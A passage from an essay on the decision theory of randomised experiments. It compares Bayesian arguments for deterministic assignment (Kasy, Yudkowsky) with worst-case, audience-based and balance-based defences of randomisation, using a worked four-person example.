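Some single assignment is therefore always among the best designs, and if only one assignment is best, randomising is strictly worse. With prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three splits have average losses of 8, 4.8 and 3.2. Complete randomisation averages 5.33, so she should use split 3.

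Whether the best assignment is unique depends on what the experimenter has measured. If she has measured nothing, all equal splits look the same to her, and she loses nothing by randomising among them. If she has a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, no two people have the same value, and there is usually one best split, up to swapping the two groups.

Kasy gives an example with four people whose measurements are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each outcome equals the measurement, plus 1 if the person is treated, plus noise with variance 1. The expected squared error of the estimated treatment effect is 2.7 if the experimenter splits the four equally at random, and 1.5 if she pairs people with adjacent measurements and treats one of each pair at random. It is 1.0 if she always puts 0 and 3 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other. The ranking is the same if outcomes instead fall with the square of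 the measurement.

The ranking reverses, however, if the untreated outcomes are 0, 2, 2 and 0, as they might be for an illness that is mildest in middle age. The supposedly best split then has an expected squared error of 5, compared with 3 for pairing and 2.33 for the random split. Kasy accepts that the ranking depends on the prior and recommends priors that favour smooth relationships.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, made a similar case against randomised algorithms in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). He discusses a program that combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts by following the weighted majority and halving the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the program makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A version that picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n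 mistakes on average. With 16 experts and 100 mistakes by the best, the limits are about 251 for the first version and 145 for the randomised one.

Yudkowsky attributes the randomised algorithm's better bound to the assumption that the opponent can foresee the majority vote but not the random draws. The proof fails if the opponent also knows the random numbers. He therefore predicts that the deterministic version will do better on real problems, where there is rarely an opponent predicting the program's choices. In *Worse Than Random*, he argues that noise improves a deterministic method only if that method was predictably bad.

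### Where the argument stops

The argument is valid, and the dispute is about premise 3. The table compares two designs for the four people under different ways of ranking them.

| Ranking by | Split 3 every time | Complete randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss under the prior 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.33 |
| Average loss under the least favourable prior | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Expected loss under the worst list | 16 | 5.33 |
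| Loss under the worst list for the split she draws | 16 | 16 |

Against the least favourable prior, the designs have the same expected loss, as best responses to an equilibrium strategy often do. A Bayesian with this prior is therefore indifferent between randomising and not randomising. But if the prior is wrong and list 3 is the true one, only complete randomisation keeps the expected loss at 5.33.

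Kasy also claims the result for worst-case loss, but he takes the worst state separately for each assignment and then averages, as in the last row. This is equivalent to facing an adversary who sees the draw, and randomising never helps against such an adversary. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Experimenters* (2020) that their model differs from Kasy's on this point.

The third row is more natural for a trial, since how a patient would respond to each treatment can't depend on a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Those responses don't depend on a fixed split either, so a fixed split fails only through bad luck. The odds of bad luck come from the experimenter's prior with a fixed split and from the coin with a random draw.

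Zollman (2020) notes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that under expected-utility theory a coin toss is never strictly better than all the alternatives, but under some worst-case rules it can be. An experimenter who follows such a rule may want to toss again as soon as she sees the result, as Student wanted to redraw an unlucky arrangement of plots.

### Worst cases without an opponent

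Jacob Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, accepts the Bayesian argument as "pretty iron-clad" but denies that one should always reason from a prior. One of his examples is a job-training programme. If the experimenter assigns people at random and the trainees then earn more, she has a strong case that the training caused the difference. With any other method, the assignment may be related to something else that affects earnings. She could try to model every such factor, but people run experiments on subjects they know little about.

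His other main example comes from software. A programmer can check whether a single input is valid, but not whether it came from the right probability distribution. If a component works well only for a particular distribution, every component that feeds it must produce inputs from that distribution. A component with a worst-case guarantee works on any valid input, so it can be used without knowing the distribution.

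Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking when, without an intelligent adversary, a pseudorandom number generator would not be random enough. Such a generator is deterministic, so if one always suffices, the benefit comes from the assignment being unrelated to the outcomes, not from chance itself. That is fair, but it doesn't help an experimenter who wants to choose the assignment by judgement. Banerjee and colleagues warn that even assigning by time of day or alphabetical order can fail under some priors.

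### An audience instead of an adversary

Banerjee and colleagues replace the imaginary opponent with sceptical readers, such as journal referees or a drug regulator. Their experimenter gives weight λ to the expected payoff under her own prior and weight 1 − λ to the expected payoff under the least favourable prior in her audience. The four people show how the weight matters. If she holds the prior 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and her audience might believe in any list, the best design is

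- complete randomisation if λ is below 2/3;
- a coin toss between splits 2 and 3 if λ is between 2/3 and 10/11;
- split 3 every time if λ is above 10/11.

In their model, the experimenter tests a treatment on N people and then gives it to everyone or no one. Her payoff is the share of the population with a good outcome. They prove that if every observation is valuable to her, then for almost every prior the best experiment is unique and deterministic when λ is close enough to 1. With a large sample and a fixed λ below 1, every best experiment is randomised.

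The second result needs an assumption called limited extrapolation. It requires that, for every deterministic experiment, some member of the audience has a prior under which the expected loss is at least ξ, even with perfect knowledge of the success rates the experiment samples. In an example with ξ = 1/8, the prior says that one of the two options either always works or never works for a given half of the types of people, with equal probability, and that all other success rates are ½. If the experimenter tries that option only on the other half, she learns nothing about which option is better overall. Her expected success rate is then ½, compared with 5/8 if she knew.

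A standard randomised trial with N people comes within 1/√N of the best possible payoff under any prior, while a deterministic experiment falls short by more than (1 − λ)ξ. The randomised trial therefore does better once 1/√N is less than (1 − λ)ξ. With ξ = 1/8, that requires more than 256 people if λ = ½ and more than 6,400 if λ = 0.9. Since these are only bounds, it may also do better with fewer people.

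The result depends heavily on the assumption. The number of types has to grow with the sample, because with few types and many people a deterministic experiment could try both options on every type. The audience also can't be so pessimistic that it expects both options to fail, since no experiment would then be worth running. Banerjee and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary if the experimenter cares about regret instead of payoff.

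In practice, the two sides nearly agree. Kasy suggests drawing many random assignments, for example 500, and keeping the best one under the prior, which will almost certainly be in the top 1 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues prove that keeping the best of K draws adds a loss of at most 2√(ln K / N) under any prior. With 500 draws and 10,000 people, this bound is about 0.05.

### Balance as a reason to randomise

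Philosophers have argued about randomised trials mostly in terms of balance, meaning how alike the two groups are before treatment. In 2002 John Worrall objected to the claim that randomising balances all factors, known and unknown. Researchers often run a trial only once, and if that draw is lopsided on an unknown factor, nobody will notice. In the example, if list 1 is true, complete randomisation produces the loss of 16 one time in three. The equilibrium guarantee is an average over draws, so it doesn't answer Worrall's objection.

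Martinez and Teira (2024), in *Why Experimental Balance Is Still a Reason to Randomize*, concede this but argue that he considers only one kind of balance. They call it Millean, after John Stuart Mill, who wanted the groups to be exactly alike in everything except the treatment. R. A. Fisher instead used randomisation to measure how much uncontrolled factors could contribute to the observed difference, so imbalance makes an estimate less precise but not invalid. For a Bayesian like Kasy, a split is balanced if it makes the estimate accurate under the prior.

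They defend randomising on the grounds that researchers disagree. A split that is optimal under one researcher's prior won't persuade a colleague who doesn't share it, whereas a random assignment is good enough for both. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright had already objected in 2018 that refusing to use prior knowledge holds back cumulative progress, though they accept randomisation as the lesser evil when experimenters disagree. Martinez and Teira answer that trials can use prior knowledge through blocking, and that scientists disagree about the relevant factors more often than Deaton and Cartwright suppose.

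Worrall grants that randomising stops experimenters from steering favoured patients into one group, but credits the benefit to blinding, which keeps experimenters from knowing which treatment each patient gets. Martinez and Teira reply that nobody can choose blindly which factors to balance.

### How much she has to rule out

Disagreement matters only if it covers states where the proposed split does badly. If everyone agrees that list 3 is impossible, split 3 has no loss under either remaining list, so the experimenter should use it every time. The smallest worst-case loss and the largest Bayes risk are then both zero.

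She doesn't need to be that certain. Suppose she and her readers allow any prior that gives list 3 a probability of at most c. Split 3 then has an average loss of at most 16c. If c is below 1/3, no other design can guarantee an average loss this low, so she shouldn't randomise even if she plans for the worst of these priors. If c is above 1/3, complete randomisation is best and guarantees an average loss of at most 5.33.
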